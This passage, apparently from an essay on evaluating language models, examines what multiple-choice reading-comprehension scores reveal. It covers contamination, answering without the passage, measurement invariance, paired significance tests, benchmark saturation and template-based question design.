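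The choice of items matters as much as their number. If a reader scores 95% on easy and hard items alike, a right answer is no evidence of reading on the items that Liusie and colleagues' passage-free system did best on, where it scored 99%. On the items it did worst on, where it scored 24%, each right answer favors reading by about 4 to 1, so four of them would be stronger evidence than ten right answers on average items.

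A system that has the passage may also answer correctly by matching words, without understanding the text. If such a system scored 85%, ten right answers would favour understanding over word matching by only 3 to 1.

People and machines differ most in the "odds before". A teacher already knows that pupils who take a reading test can usually read to some extent and normally look at the passage. If the odds of understanding were 9 to 1 before the test, one right answer that multiplies them by 1.7 raises them to about 15 to 1. Nobody knows as much about a new system, so nearly all the evidence has to come from the test. The same right answers can therefore justify a confident conclusion about a pupil but only a tentative one about a machine, even if both could have guessed equally well.

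### Items that were already online

Teachers typically write questions their pupils have not seen, and a pupil who had seen one would still have to remember it. A language model trains on huge amounts of web text, which may include the test, its answers or both. A model that has memorised an item can almost always answer it correctly without reading the passage, so a correct answer to that item is no evidence of reading.

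Reading tests taken from exams are especially likely to appear in a model's training data. Lai and colleagues collected RACE from three public websites in 2017, so its questions were online before any current model existed. In *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 42 language models on 793 reading items from Cambridge English exams. The researchers could not rule out that some models had been trained on the items or their answers, because the items were public before many of the models were trained and outsiders can't audit the training data of commercial models.

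In *BenchMarker*, Balepur and colleagues measured how often test items appear online. They took up to 1,000 items from each of 12 benchmarks, searched the web for the question and its answer, and had a language model judge whether the results contained the item itself, not just the relevant fact. They found 45% of the MMLU items and 47% of the TruthfulQA items, but almost none from HellaSwag. Items from student exams turned up more often than others because flashcard and tutoring sites reprint them. These figures are probably too low, because human annotators usually agreed with the items this method flagged but also found many that it missed.

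The effect on scores was less consistent. Ten models averaged 85% on the MMLU items that were online and 75% on the rest, but on eight of the 12 benchmarks they did slightly worse on the online items. A model may not have trained on an item that is online, let alone memorised it, and the two groups of items may differ in difficulty. Removing the online items didn't change the ranking of the ten models. None of the 12 benchmarks tests the reading of a passage, so the size of the effect on reading scores is uncertain. The evidence doesn't support dismissing high scores as memory, but a tester who uses a public exam can't take the first assumption for granted.

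### Practice on a scale no pupil could match

Exam practice and coaching can teach people tricks too, but people can only practise so much, which limits the effect. The RACE++ training set has 100,388 questions. A pupil who did 20 every day would need nearly 14 years to finish it, and would have read a great deal by then.

A network trained on the same questions learns whatever raises its accuracy, including patterns in the answer options that have nothing to do with reading. Some of what it learns works only on one test. Even when given the passages, Liusie and colleagues' network scored 21 points higher on ReClor after training on 4,638 ReClor questions than after training on RACE++. A pupil moving from school English to a graduate admission exam would probably struggle as well, but few pupils work through thousands of practice questions, as networks routinely do.

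Developers can also build their own understanding of a test into a program. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) points out that the kinds of task in human intelligence tests are known in advance. A developer can work out the general solution and code it, much as Evans did in the 1960s with his program ANALOGY. Such a program's success on the test would be evidence of how well the programmer understood the problems.

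Developers of current language models increasingly include test-like material in general training, so the assumption remains doubtful even though these models don't need separate training for each reading test. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) note in *Position* that the boundary between general training and training for particular tasks has blurred. Two models with the same score may have had very different amounts of practice, and outsiders usually can't find out how much.

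### People who answer without the passage

Exam researchers have long known that people can answer many reading questions without reading the passage. Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues (1990), in *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without Passages on the SAT*, gave undergraduates reading items from the SAT, an American college admission test, with the passages removed. The students scored well above chance. Those with higher verbal SAT scores did better, and the items they found hard tended to be the same ones that were hard for test-takers who had the passage. Katz and colleagues concluded that the test substantially measured things unrelated to reading comprehension.

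Freedle and Kostin disputed this in 1994. According to *The SAT Reading Task in Question*, the reply by Katz's group, Freedle and Kostin tried to predict how hard items were from 65 features, 46 of the passage and 19 of the question. Passage features accounted for a large share of the differences in difficulty, sometimes more than half, and question features for little. The comparison somewhat favoured the passage, because there were more than twice as many passage features to choose from. But the two findings are compatible, since a difficult passage can make an item harder for people who read it and still leave someone who has not read it with a better than even chance of answering correctly.

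Before the SAT changed in 1994, Powers and Wilson tried items like the new ones on students from eight secondary schools (*Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, 1993). Education Week (1994) reported that 350 students without passages beat chance but scored below the 10,000 who had taken the new test normally in a trial. The students most often said that they had looked for answers consistent with the other questions about the same passage, or had pieced together the passage's theme from all the questions and options. These strategies were also the most likely to work, and they take some verbal reasoning, so the students were not simply exploiting bad wording. A later study, *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without the Passages on the SAT–I*, however, classed more than 60% of the revised test's items as flawed.

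Items that can be answered without the passage can do practical harm when a test is used to diagnose reading disorders. *"Passageless" Administration of the Nelson–Denny Reading Comprehension Test* (Ready, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2013) describes a 2006 study by Keenan and Betjemann of the Gray Oral Reading Test, in which a child reads passages aloud and answers questions. Without the passages, test-takers beat chance on 56 of the 65 items. Children with a reading disorder did as well as other children on items that didn't need the passage, and worse on items that did. A test made up only of items that didn't need the passage would have missed the disorder. According to PAR, which sells the test, the comprehension questions in the fifth edition are completely revised and use an open-ended format that makes them depend on the passage.

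Ready and colleagues studied the Nelson–Denny test, which American colleges and testing organisations use when adults ask for extra time. They gave 115 undergraduates the questions from both versions without the passages. The students averaged 43% on one version and 45% on the other, where chance is 20% because each question has five options. Students with high scores on a separate verbal comprehension test got 47% to 50% right, and those with average or lower scores got 34% to 37%. A student with a large vocabulary and a reading disorder could therefore get a normal score and be refused extra time. Science questions were also much easier to guess than humanities questions, with about 55% right against 30%.

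After correction for guessing, the students' 44% on a five-option test becomes 0.30, compared with 0.43 for the passage-free system on RACE++. The comparison is rough because the tests differ and the system, unlike the students, had trained for the task. But people can clearly also answer some reading questions without reading the passage.

People and systems find many of the same questions easy. When Liusie and colleagues' volunteers answered without the passages, they did far better on the items where the system working without passages was most certain. But on the 50 items where the passage had added least for the system, seeing it raised the volunteers' accuracy by more than 20 points and the system's by 3.

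People who can answer questions without a passage may still use it when they have it. Schroeder and Tiffin-Richards, in *Kognitive Verarbeitung von Leseverständnisitems mit und ohne Text*, confirmed with 366 students that people can solve German reading items without the text. When the students had the text, their answers depended partly on general verbal ability and partly on the processes readers use to connect the parts of a text, so the items did measure some reading.

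The contrast that Dunietz and colleagues drew holds only in part. A person's score alone doesn't establish that they read the passage, and *Increasing the Routine Feasibility of Passage Independence Checks for Multiple Choice Tests* notes that makers of reading tests still don't always check whether their items require it. We can still usually conclude that a person who answers correctly can read, because people's verbal abilities tend to go together. Someone who can reconstruct the theme of a missing passage can almost certainly read one. Language models show a similar tendency. The largest models in OKBench, the test on a single day's news, did well both with and without the articles. But developers can also build a system that, unlike anyone who sits a school exam, has one of these abilities without the other. The network that Liusie and colleagues trained on options alone got 42% on RACE++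 without ever learning to use a passage for the task.

### What exams leave out

An exam exists to tell candidates apart. Test makers measure how well an item does this by its discrimination, the correlation between getting the item right and the total score:

discrimination = corr(v, s)

Here v is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and s is the candidate's total. If every candidate gets an item right, v never varies, so the item doesn't distinguish between candidates and a test maker has no reason to keep it. An exam on the Mina story would not ask where the pot was while Mina ran after her hat, because anyone who can explain the carrots knows that the pot was on the bridge.

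Leaving out questions that everyone would get right is harmless and saves time when the test-takers are people. Dunietz and colleagues objected that nobody has checked whether machines can answer those questions. They argued that tests designed for humans skip much of the understanding that machines lacked and that applications may need. A program that helps someone decide whether to sue, for example, has to keep track of who was where and what happened first. Writing new questions doesn't automatically solve the problem, because people tend to ask about what interests them and don't think to ask about the obvious.

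Dunietz and colleagues tested this on two stories from RACE. They wrote 201 multiple-choice questions about where things were, the order of events, causes and motives. XLNet, a 2019 language model that they had trained on RACE, scored 81.75% on the original test. On the new questions it scored 37%, compared with 15% for chance and an average of 96% for two people. After correction for guessing, its score fell from 0.76 on the original test to 0.26 on the new questions. On questions about place and time, which should be easiest for a person, its corrected score was only 0.16.

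Part of the drop probably came from the new distractors, which deliberately reused words from the passage or slightly altered the correct answer, whereas XLNet had trained on items with weaker distractors. Two stories are also a small sample, and current models are much better readers than XLNet. Still, people had almost no trouble with the questions. A system could therefore get a good exam score and fail on easy questions about the same kind of story, a combination teachers don't have to worry about in their pupils.

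Treating a correct answer as evidence of comprehension assumes that whoever gave it would also do well on other questions. Exam makers can check this assumption for people by trying a test on a sample of those it is meant for and seeing whether the scores predict how they do outside the test. This check doesn't cover a machine, because a machine doesn't belong to the population sampled.

### Whether the test measures the same ability

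Psychologists have a formal condition for using one test on two groups. Sühr and colleagues explain it with a simple model of how a test-taker's score on item i depends on an ability that nobody can observe directly:

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

Here ξ is the ability, αᵢ is the item's starting level, λᵢ is how strongly the item reflects the ability, and εᵢ is everything else, including luck. For items that are simply right or wrong, researchers usually replace the straight line with a curve. The test has measurement invariance for a group g if

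F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

where F is the distribution of the scores. In words, among test-takers with the same ability, belonging to the group makes no difference to how they score. Suppose a girl and a language model read equally well, but the model has also learned that long options tend to be right. The model then has a better chance on the Mina item, whose key is the longest option, and a test full of such items would rank it above her. The condition fails, and the difference in their scores is not a difference in reading.

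Much of the evidence that human tests fail this condition in language models comes from personality questionnaires. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarises a 2023 study in which three models tended to agree both with statements and with their opposites. Their answers also didn't group into the questionnaire's five traits, as people's do. A review, *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), concludes from several such studies that the same questionnaire does not measure the same property in people and models. This is weak evidence about reading tests, though, because reading items, unlike requests for self-description, have right answers that don't depend on who is taking the test.

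Results on exam items are more mixed. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank, 2025) compared how 18 models and people responded to items in three subjects. The models resembled people more on reading than on the other subjects, and the larger models became more human-like after a correction for overconfidence. But the correlations were not very strong, and the researchers advised against using models in place of people to try out new exams.

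Chen and colleagues examined whether the test items that separate strong from weak readers among people also separate strong from weak models. They ran each of their 42 models with four prompts and treated the 168 combinations as test-takers. For each Cambridge item, they correlated the test-takers' success with their scores on the other items at the same level of English, then compared the result with how well the item separated strong from weak human learners. The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.231, where 1 would mean that both put the items in the same order and 0 that the orders were unrelated. An item that separates good from poor readers among people is therefore only slightly more likely than another to separate good from poor models.

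That figure isn't as bad as it looks, because the researchers didn't have the original exam forms or the individual learners' answers, so even perfect invariance might not have produced a correlation near 1. When they predicted the same quantity from the items' difficulty for real learners, the correlation was only 0.246. The wrong answers are more informative. Models were somewhat more likely to choose the distractors that attracted many people, with a correlation of 0.315 across 502 items. But the correlation between people and models was only 0.086 for whether a distractor attracted mainly the weaker test-takers. A distractor that attracts poor readers doesn't reliably attract the poorer models, which suggests that models make their mistakes for different reasons.

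Models are also poor at predicting what people find difficult. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026), all the models had trouble identifying the hard items of a large reading and writing test, and GPT 5.4 tended to rate items as easier than they were for people. In contrast, *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models for Estimating the Reading Comprehension* (2025) found that OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o classified difficulty well, although their estimates covered a narrower range than the difficulties calculated from students' answers. Misjudging difficulty is different from misreading a text, so these results are only indirect evidence about invariance.

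Researchers draw different conclusions from the misfit. Sühr and colleagues want to replace human tests with tests made for AI. They add that invariance may also fail between two language models trained on different material. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) agrees that researchers must establish invariance before they compare groups, but argues that a poor fit may come from the test and doesn't prove that the ability is absent. It therefore recommends redesigning the test and keeping the concept.

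The second position is more convincing for reading. Whether Mina's soup spilled is a fact about the story, and a system can get such facts right while making mistakes that no person would make. Invariance matters when comparing a machine's score with a human one. XLNet scored 81.75% on RACE, well above crowd workers' 73.3%, which would normally mean that it was the better reader. Dunietz and colleagues also tested it with their own questions about two of the stories in RACE. People found these questions easy, but XLNet got little more than a third right.

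## What a multiple-choice score can still show

Most faults of multiple-choice tests raise scores. The right answer is among the options, guessing earns marks, and careless wording gives answers away. The format may therefore explain much of a high score, but it is less likely to explain a low one. Dunietz and colleagues relied on this in 2020, when they gave a system a multiple-choice test of their own and treated its failure as strong evidence that it did not understand stories.

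### Why a wrong answer can count for more

If a reader who understands the passage gets 95% of the items right and a non-reader gets 57%, a right answer favours understanding by only 1.7 to 1. A wrong answer favours the non-reader by 8.6 to 1 (0.43/0.05), so just over four right answers are needed to cancel one wrong one.

The second ratio depends heavily on how rarely good readers make mistakes. If unclear questions lowered their accuracy to 80%, a non-reader would be only about twice as likely as a good reader to answer wrongly (0.43/0.20). Anyone who draws conclusions from a machine's failure therefore has to show that competent readers succeed on the same items.

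### The pilot of 2020

XLNet scored 81.75% on RACE but far lower on a test of 201 questions about two RACE stories. Of these questions, 29% were about place and time, and the rest were about causes and motives. Each question had at least four options, with an average of 5.1.

Every question had at least one partner that asked for the same information in different words, often with different distractors. In one story, a man tricks Mr. Green into driving him home by promising to guide him to a hotel. One question asks what happened when the two drove together, and the answer is that they came to a small house. Its partner asks how the man's directions turned out, and the answer is that they led to where the man wanted to go. The 201 questions formed 98 groups of variants, and XLNet got credit for a group only if it answered every version correctly.

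| | XLNet | Chance | People (average of two) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single questions | 37% | 15% | 96% |
| Variant groups | 20% | 4% | 93% |

XLNet did worst on place and time, where it got 14% of the groups right and the people got 90%. Nearly all the groups were pairs, so the overall figures imply that when XLNet got one version right, it got the other right only about 54% of the time (0.20/0.37), compared with 97% for the people. Much of XLNet's 37% must have come from luck or from the wording of particular questions.

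The pilot used only two stories, which can't show how much results vary from story to story, however many questions each one has. The two people were colleagues of the researchers and had non-technical degrees. Dunietz and colleagues tested only XLNet. They expected other leading models to do no better because those models were of the same general type.

The scoring rule also seems harsher on the machine than on the people, who presumably chose once per question. When a question had more than four options, the researchers split the wrong answers into sets, added the correct answer to each set, and required XLNet to choose it every time. With seven options, a guesser would have to pick correctly from four options twice, a 1 in 16 chance instead of 1 in 7.

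This rule may not have lowered XLNet's score, though. Networks for RACE usually scored each option separately. If XLNet did too, the key would outscore the other options in every set exactly when it had the highest score overall, so splitting the options would not change the result. The appropriate chance level would then be about 20%, as for a single choice among all the options, and XLNet would be closer to guessing than the published chance level of 15% suggests.

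None of these limits comes close to explaining a 59-point gap. The distractors are a bigger concern, because XLNet had learned the task from weaker ones. Its failure shows that what it learned from RACE did not carry over to easy questions about RACE's own stories, though other training might have helped.

The questions are in the paper's supplementary material, but nobody seems to have published results for a later model, so the pilot is still evidence only about a system from 2019. A new run would have to deal with possible contamination, since the questions have been public for six years.

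### When the options lower a score

A wrong choice is weaker evidence that a system doesn't know the answer if the options can mislead a system that does. Huang and colleagues provide a way to measure this, since they asked the same questions about long recordings in both multiple-choice and written-answer formats. Excluding written answers of middling quality, they found that models picked the right option 78% of the time when they could write the answer and 56% of the time when they couldn't.

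A right choice is therefore 1.4 times as likely (0.78/0.56) from a model that can write the answer as from one that cannot. A wrong choice is twice as likely (0.44/0.22) from a model that cannot write the answer as from one that can. A wrong choice is still the stronger evidence, but by much less than in the example with 95% and 57%.

Chandak and colleagues found a similar imbalance in mathematics. They compared a 7-billion-parameter model's multiple-choice and written answers to hard problems. When only one of the two was correct, it was the multiple-choice answer 85% of the time.

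Ambiguous questions lower scores too. For *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?* (2022), Sugawara, Nangia and colleagues had trained crowd workers write 4,340 four-option questions about passages from seven sources. Two other workers then answered each question. At least one of them agreed with the writer on 90.3% of the questions, but both did on only 65.7%.

Other people scored 87.4% on the 90.3% and 93.1% on the 65.7%. Eight models averaged 74.6% and 78.2%. Questions on which people agree tend to be easier as well as clearer, so ambiguity explains only part of the increase. But the disputed questions lowered people's scores more than the models', which made the models look slightly closer to people than they were.

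Items that every strong model gets wrong are also worth checking. If many models choose the same "wrong" option, the answer key may be wrong. In *From Small to Large*, the medical study from November 2026, all twelve models missed the same 107 of 3,076 questions, and the researchers inspected those on which at least eight models had chosen the same option.

Finally, a model may fail because it can't handle the format. *Adapting Qwen3 to Tajik from 0.6B to 8B* (2026) used the Tajik version of Belebele, a test with 900 questions about short passages. The smallest unmodified model, with 0.6 billion parameters, chose "A" on 95% of the questions, although no letter was correct on more than 28% of them. Its score is therefore almost useless as a measure of how well it understands Tajik. For this reason, the paper did not interpret changes in such models' scores as changes in understanding.

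Guo and colleagues showed how much fixing the format can matter. They asked models to forecast readers' success on RACE items, but the models started answering the items instead. When the researchers began each reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", the forecasts improved, even though the models and the permitted answers stayed the same. The chance that a reader who succeeded had a higher forecast than one who failed rose from 49% to 62%, averaged over three Qwen3 models.

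They also suggest a check that needs no answer key. Testers can add up the probabilities of the permitted answers' first tokens before rescaling them. If the total is usually below one half, the model was probably about to write something else, and a poor result may come from how the tester read the answer.

### Comparing two systems on the same items

Users often want to know which of two systems is better, and for this purpose a test's faults matter less if they help both systems equally. Chance still matters, however. Suppose system X scores 83% and system Y scores 80% on a test of 1,000 items. If each system had taken its own random sample of items, the standard error of the difference would be

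SE = √(0.83 × 0.17/1,000 + 0.80 × 0.20/1,000) = 0.0174

The 3-point lead is 1.7 standard errors, which falls short of the 1.96 needed for significance at the usual 5% level. But the systems took the same items, so we can compare their results item by item:

| | Y right | Y wrong |
|---|---|---|
| X right | 750 | 80 |
| X wrong | 50 | 120 |

The 870 items on which the systems had the same result don't help to decide which is better. On the other 130, one system was right 80 times and the other 50 times, a difference of 30. If the systems were equally good, these items would split like coin tosses, and the difference would have a standard error of √130, or 11.4. The actual difference is 2.6 standard errors, and chance would produce a gap this large less than once in a hundred tests.

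This calculation, McNemar's test, gives a clearer result because the same items tend to be easy or hard for both systems. If their successes had been unrelated, they would have disagreed on about 302 items instead of 130, and the lead would again be 1.7 standard errors.

*From Small to Large* used the test to compare a majority vote of all twelve models with the best single model. The vote scored 88.0% and the best model 88.3%, a difference that luck could easily explain. The researchers also concluded that they could not separate the four leading models, because the models' 95% confidence intervals overlapped on every test. Overlap alone doesn't establish this. In the example, the intervals for X and Y overlap (about 80.7% to 85.3% and 77.5% to 82.5%), yet the paired test clearly separates the systems.

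Even a paired comparison can overstate the evidence if it treats questions about the same passage as independent. Reading tests usually ask several questions about each passage, and a system that misreads a passage may get all of them wrong. Suppose the 1,000 items consist of four questions on each of 250 passages. In the extreme case, all four always have the same result, so they provide no more evidence than 250 independent items, and the lead of 2.6 standard errors shrinks to 1.3. In *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) allow for this by drawing whole paragraphs when they estimate the uncertainty of their results.

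A paired comparison also requires both models' results on every item of the same set. Someone who has only the percentages must use the weaker statistical test, which is a serious limitation when the benchmark is small. LongBench v2, the multiple-choice test on very long documents, has 503 items, so two models scoring around 60% would have to differ by about 6 points for the difference to be significant. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives scores on all 503 items and on a filtered set of 416. The filter removed 40% of the questions about code repositories and none of those about long dialogues, so scores on the two sets aren't comparable.

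Wrong answers can make comparisons between systems more precise. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (2026) models which wrong option a system chooses, as well as whether it is right. On average, this doubled the Fisher information per item, a measure of how precisely the answers measure a system's ability. That is roughly the same gain as using twice as many items, and there was an improvement on every test in the study. However, testers have to use models' answers to learn which wrong options weaker models tend to choose, because the options that attract weaker human readers don't reliably attract weaker models.

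### Rankings with and without options

A statistically significant lead on a multiple-choice test shows that one system would probably do better on more items of the same kind, but not that it would write better answers. Chandak and colleagues ranked 17 models on two tests of academic knowledge, with and without answer options, using only questions that made sense in both formats. Several models changed rank between the formats, and some of the changes were statistically significant.

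GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up in the rankings when they had to write their answers. Two models with freely available weights, R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma-3 27B, fell considerably on MMLU-Pro, and WizardLM and Llama 4 Scout fell on GPQA Diamond. Chandak and colleagues suggest that the commercial models rose because their developers optimise them for conversation. That is plausible, but the rankings alone aren't enough to confirm it.

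The same thing happened with the questions about long recordings, which are closer to a reading test because the answers depend on supplied material. These are the scores that Huang and colleagues report for five commercial models:

| Model | Multiple choice | Written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 74.6% | 50.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.3% | 49.4% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash | 68.1% | 42.4% |
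| Gemini 3 Flash | 66.3% | 54.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1% | 41.3% |

Gemini 3 Flash was fourth on multiple choice but first on written answers, while the other four stayed in the same order. Someone using the multiple-choice scores to choose a model for writing answers would have picked the wrong one. But all five models beat every open-weight model in both formats. The best open-weight scores were 54.5% on multiple choice and 30.1% on written answers. The open-weight models couldn't take in the longest recordings, but they were also behind on the short ones. The multiple-choice test thus separated the stronger group from the weaker one but did not reliably rank the models within the stronger group.

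The format can also change how far one model leads another. *From Small to Large* compared a smaller and a larger model from each of six developers. The larger model led by an average of 10.1 points with answer options and 13.4 points without them. The lead was wider without options for all six developers. The researchers conclude that multiple choice makes small models look closer to large ones.

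Guessing would have this effect even if small and large models used the options equally well. On four-option items, lucky guesses shrink the score gap produced by any difference in knowledge by a quarter, because the weaker system has more questions left to guess. Taking a quarter off the 13.4-point gap leaves 10.05 points, almost exactly the gap with options. Both groups gained much more from the options than guessing can explain, but they gained about equally. Correcting the multiple-choice scores for chance would therefore restore the gap, at least on average.

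### How short the short term is

Dunietz and colleagues expected multiple-choice tests to be useful only in the short term. A test can stop being useful when the leading systems all get nearly the same score. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a test saturated if the top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems achievable, and stagnated if they are indistinguishable but may still be far from that score.

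Systems made most of the possible progress on RACE in two years. The best system that its creators tried in 2017 scored 44.1%, and RoBERTa scored 83.2% in 2019. In 2022, the best system that Sugawara and colleagues trained scored 86.8%. The highest achievable score is probably around 94.5%, the share of questions that RACE's creators judged sound.

The 2022 experiment by Sugawara and colleagues also shows that the same kind of passage can still yield questions that are hard for models. On new questions about RACE passages, the best system scored 85.0%, close to its score on RACE, and the eight models averaged 80.8%, while people scored 91.2%. Other workers wrote questions while a different model tried to answer them, and they earned a bonus when it failed. On those questions the eight models averaged only 65.0%, while people still scored 89.4%. Questions that one model gets wrong tend to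 be hard for similar models too, so the gap on these questions partly reflects how they were selected. Even so, systems that were close to the ceiling on RACE struggled with questions that gave people little trouble.

Scores on PubMedQA have stalled at a lower level. The test asks questions about the abstracts of biomedical papers, with "yes", "no" and "maybe" as the options. According to *From Small to Large*, the best score was 78.2% in 2022, 81.2% in 2023 and 81.6% in September 2026. A human expert scored 78.0%. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, came last among fourteen models on each of the study's three other tests. But it scored 77.8% on PubMedQA, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 200 times as many parameters, scored 76.0%.

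A test on which those two models score level can't be measuring much of what separates them elsewhere. The cause might be disputed answer keys, since the expert did no better, or a real difficulty that all the models share. The scores alone don't show whether the test is saturated or the models have stopped improving.

Yao and colleagues found that gpt-6-luna, a 2026 model, scored 88.2% on MultiRC, another reading test. MultiRC questions can have several correct options, so the model judges each option separately. Answering "no" every time would score 55.6%. On a scale where that baseline is 0 and a perfect score is 1, the model scores 0.73. This leaves more room for improvement than the raw score does, though some of the remaining errors may be in the answer key.

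Akhtar and colleagues looked for saturation in 60 widely used tests and found that 29 had a high or very high degree of it. They calculated

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE and S = exp(−R²)

where s₁ and s₅ are the scores of the best and fifth-best models, SE is the standard error of the difference, and S is the degree of saturation, from 0 to 1. To stop very large tests from dominating, they replaced the number of items with its square root when computing SE.

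This choice has a large effect. If the best model scored 83% and the fifth 80% on 1,000 items, the formula would treat the test as if it had about 32 items, and S would be 0.91 (very high saturation). With the actual number, S would be 0.05 (low). Akhtar and colleagues checked this and found that the order of the 60 tests hardly changed (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same category. The study is therefore good evidence about which tests are more saturated than others, but weaker evidence that about half of them are saturated.

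The multiple-choice format itself doesn't seem to be why tests become saturated. Tests with fixed options were not clearly more saturated than tests with open answers, although the two groups also differed in age. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, gives saturation rates of 54.5% for tests more than five years old and 42.9% for tests less than two years old, but Akhtar and colleagues themselves describe this trend as not statistically significant.

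They also point out that saturation can be good news, because a saturated score on a valid test means that systems have solved the task. RACE doesn't meet that condition, because systems could answer more than half of the questions in its extended version without the passage. A near-perfect score would therefore not show that a system had read the passages.

### Uses for a saturated test

A test that no longer separates the best models may still separate weaker ones. On questions from the American medical licensing exam, the six larger models in *From Small to Large* scored within 5.9 points of one another, while the six smaller ones ranged from 67.5% to 94.0%. Hospitals that must keep patient data on their own computers often need a small model, and they can still use this test to rule out the weaker ones. Across all four tests in the study, all the models solved the same 47% of the questions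 and none solved another 3.5%, so only the remaining half could affect the ranking.

Developers can also use an old reading test to check a model that is still in training. The researchers who adapted Qwen3 to Tajik measured how well their models predicted Tajik text, and also tested them on the Belebele questions. Better prediction did not mean better understanding, as the paper's title states, and without the reading test they might have mistaken one for the other. They compared each trained model with its starting point on the same 900 questions, which makes small changes easier to detect.

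A high starting score makes it easier to notice damage. Suppose a model gets 950 of 1,000 items right, then 935 after an update, because it lost 20 items it used to get right and gained 5 it used to get wrong. The net loss is 15 items, and the standard error is the square root of the 25 items that changed, or 5. A drop of 1.5 points is therefore 3 standard errors. If the model often changed its answers arbitrarily, a drop of this size would be indistinguishable from chance.

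Researchers can also damage the text instead of the model. *Every Time I Hire a Linguist, Inference Costs Go Down* (2026), a study of methods for shortening prompts, uses RACE to measure how accuracy changes with the amount of text removed. Yao and colleagues did something similar with MultiRC. They kept a quarter of each paragraph's sentences, choosing those that gpt-6-luna judged most necessary for one question, and then asked the paragraph's other questions as well.

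The model got 77% on the questions for which the sentences had been chosen, compared with 67% when sentences were deleted at random. On the other questions it got 67%, no better than the 68% after random deletion and far below its 88.2% with the full text. Since the same model answered every time, the loss must come from the missing text. Removing individual words instead of whole sentences did much less harm, and the model scored 81% on the other questions with a quarter of the text left.

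A score that doesn't drop is harder to interpret. Yao and colleagues repeated the experiment with FEVER, in which a model judges whether a document supports a claim. The model gave the original document's answer 25 points more often with selected sentences than with random ones. But it often gave that answer when the evidence for it was gone, and the researchers found no detectable difference between the two conditions in how often its answer matched what the remaining sentences supported.

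Multiple-choice tests can also miss damage to a model. When Wen and colleagues removed half of a model's weights, its multiple-choice accuracy fell by about 3 points, while the accuracy of its written answers fell by 9. A drop on a saturated test is therefore a good reason to look for damage, but a steady score doesn't rule damage out, so developers need to check written answers too.

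## How to build and report a multiple-choice reading test that says more

Test makers can reduce most of the weaknesses of multiple-choice reading tests without giving up the format. But each remedy deals with one weakness, and some make another worse.

### Deciding what to ask

To cover the obvious facts that exams leave out, Dunietz and colleagues wanted test makers to decide what a reader should understand before anyone writes a question. For stories they proposed a template of understanding, which has four groups of questions:

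- space: where people and things are, how they stand relative to each other, and where events happen;
- time: what happens, in what order, and how long each state of affairs lasts;
- cause: how events and conditions lead to later ones;
- motive: how the characters' beliefs, wishes and feelings lead to what they do.

The four groups come from a 1995 study by Zwaan and colleagues on what people keep track of when they read stories. The template sets a minimum. It has no questions about a story's message, for example, and few that involve counting.

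Annotators answer the template's questions about one story in plain English, and their answers form the record of understanding for that story. Causes and motives need an extra rule, because people accept many kinds of answer to "why". Dunietz and colleagues read every "why" as "why did this happen rather than some particular alternative?" The annotator follows two chains of events side by side, the one in the story and the one a different cause would have set off. In one of their examples, a plant looks brown rather than green because it is unhealthy rather than healthy, and it is unhealthy because it gets little light rather than a lot.

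Five annotators tried this on 12 stories. They placed people and things more consistently after sketching each scene, and they mostly agreed on causes and motives, though not on how to divide an explanation into steps. The paper gives only impressions of this trial and no agreement figures. Where records differ, the paper suggests merging them and weighting each fact by how many annotators included it.

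### From the record to the questions

The paper's own example is a few lines about a dog called Rover. It is raining. Rover runs out of the door when Allie arrives, barks when he feels the rain, and runs straight back in. A test writer turns each entry in the record into a question:

| Group | Entry in the record | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Space | Rover is in the yard from when he runs out until he runs in | Where was Rover when he barked? |
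| Time | Rover barks just before he runs inside | What did Rover do just before he ran back in? |
| Cause | Rover feels the rain because he has gone outside | Why did Rover feel the rain? |
| Motive | Rover would rather not have rain falling on him | What goal is Rover pursuing by running inside rather than staying put? |

The last question and the entries for space, time and motive follow the paper. The rest of the table and the options below are illustrative.

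Dunietz and colleagues used three kinds of distractor. One changes the correct answer slightly, so that it looks similar but means something else. Another reuses words from the passage, especially words that stand near those in the question. A third uses words that often go with the question's words in ordinary language. For the question about Rover's goal, the options could be:

> A. To stop being rained on.
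>
> B. To stop it from raining.
>
> C. To bark at the door.
>
> D. To get something to eat.

A is the correct answer. B rearranges it, C reuses words from the story, and D is a common reason for a dog to run indoors.

The writer makes a variant group by asking for the same fact in other words, usually with different distractors. For example, "What was Rover avoiding when he went back in?" could have the options "getting wet in the yard", "getting wet in the house", "meeting Allie at the door" and "going to see the vet". A system must answer both the original question and the variant correctly to get credit, so blind guessing succeeds once in 16 attempts instead of once in four.

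Variant groups are good at exposing lucky guesses and answers that depend on a particular wording, but much less good at exposing answers that come from general knowledge. Someone who has never seen the story could guess that a dog runs indoors to get out of the rain, and would get both versions of the question right. If a system without the passage gets 57% of single questions right, it gets 32% of the pairs right when its successes on the two versions are independent, but up to 57% when the same knowledge answers both.

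The 2020 pilot also has this problem. One question asks how the scene was probably arranged while two men drove to a house. The correct option puts them next to each other in the car, and one distractor puts the car inside the men, so the question can be answered without reading the story. Thorough coverage also takes many questions. RACE has five on this story, whereas the pilot used 201 for two stories.

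### Keeping prior knowledge out

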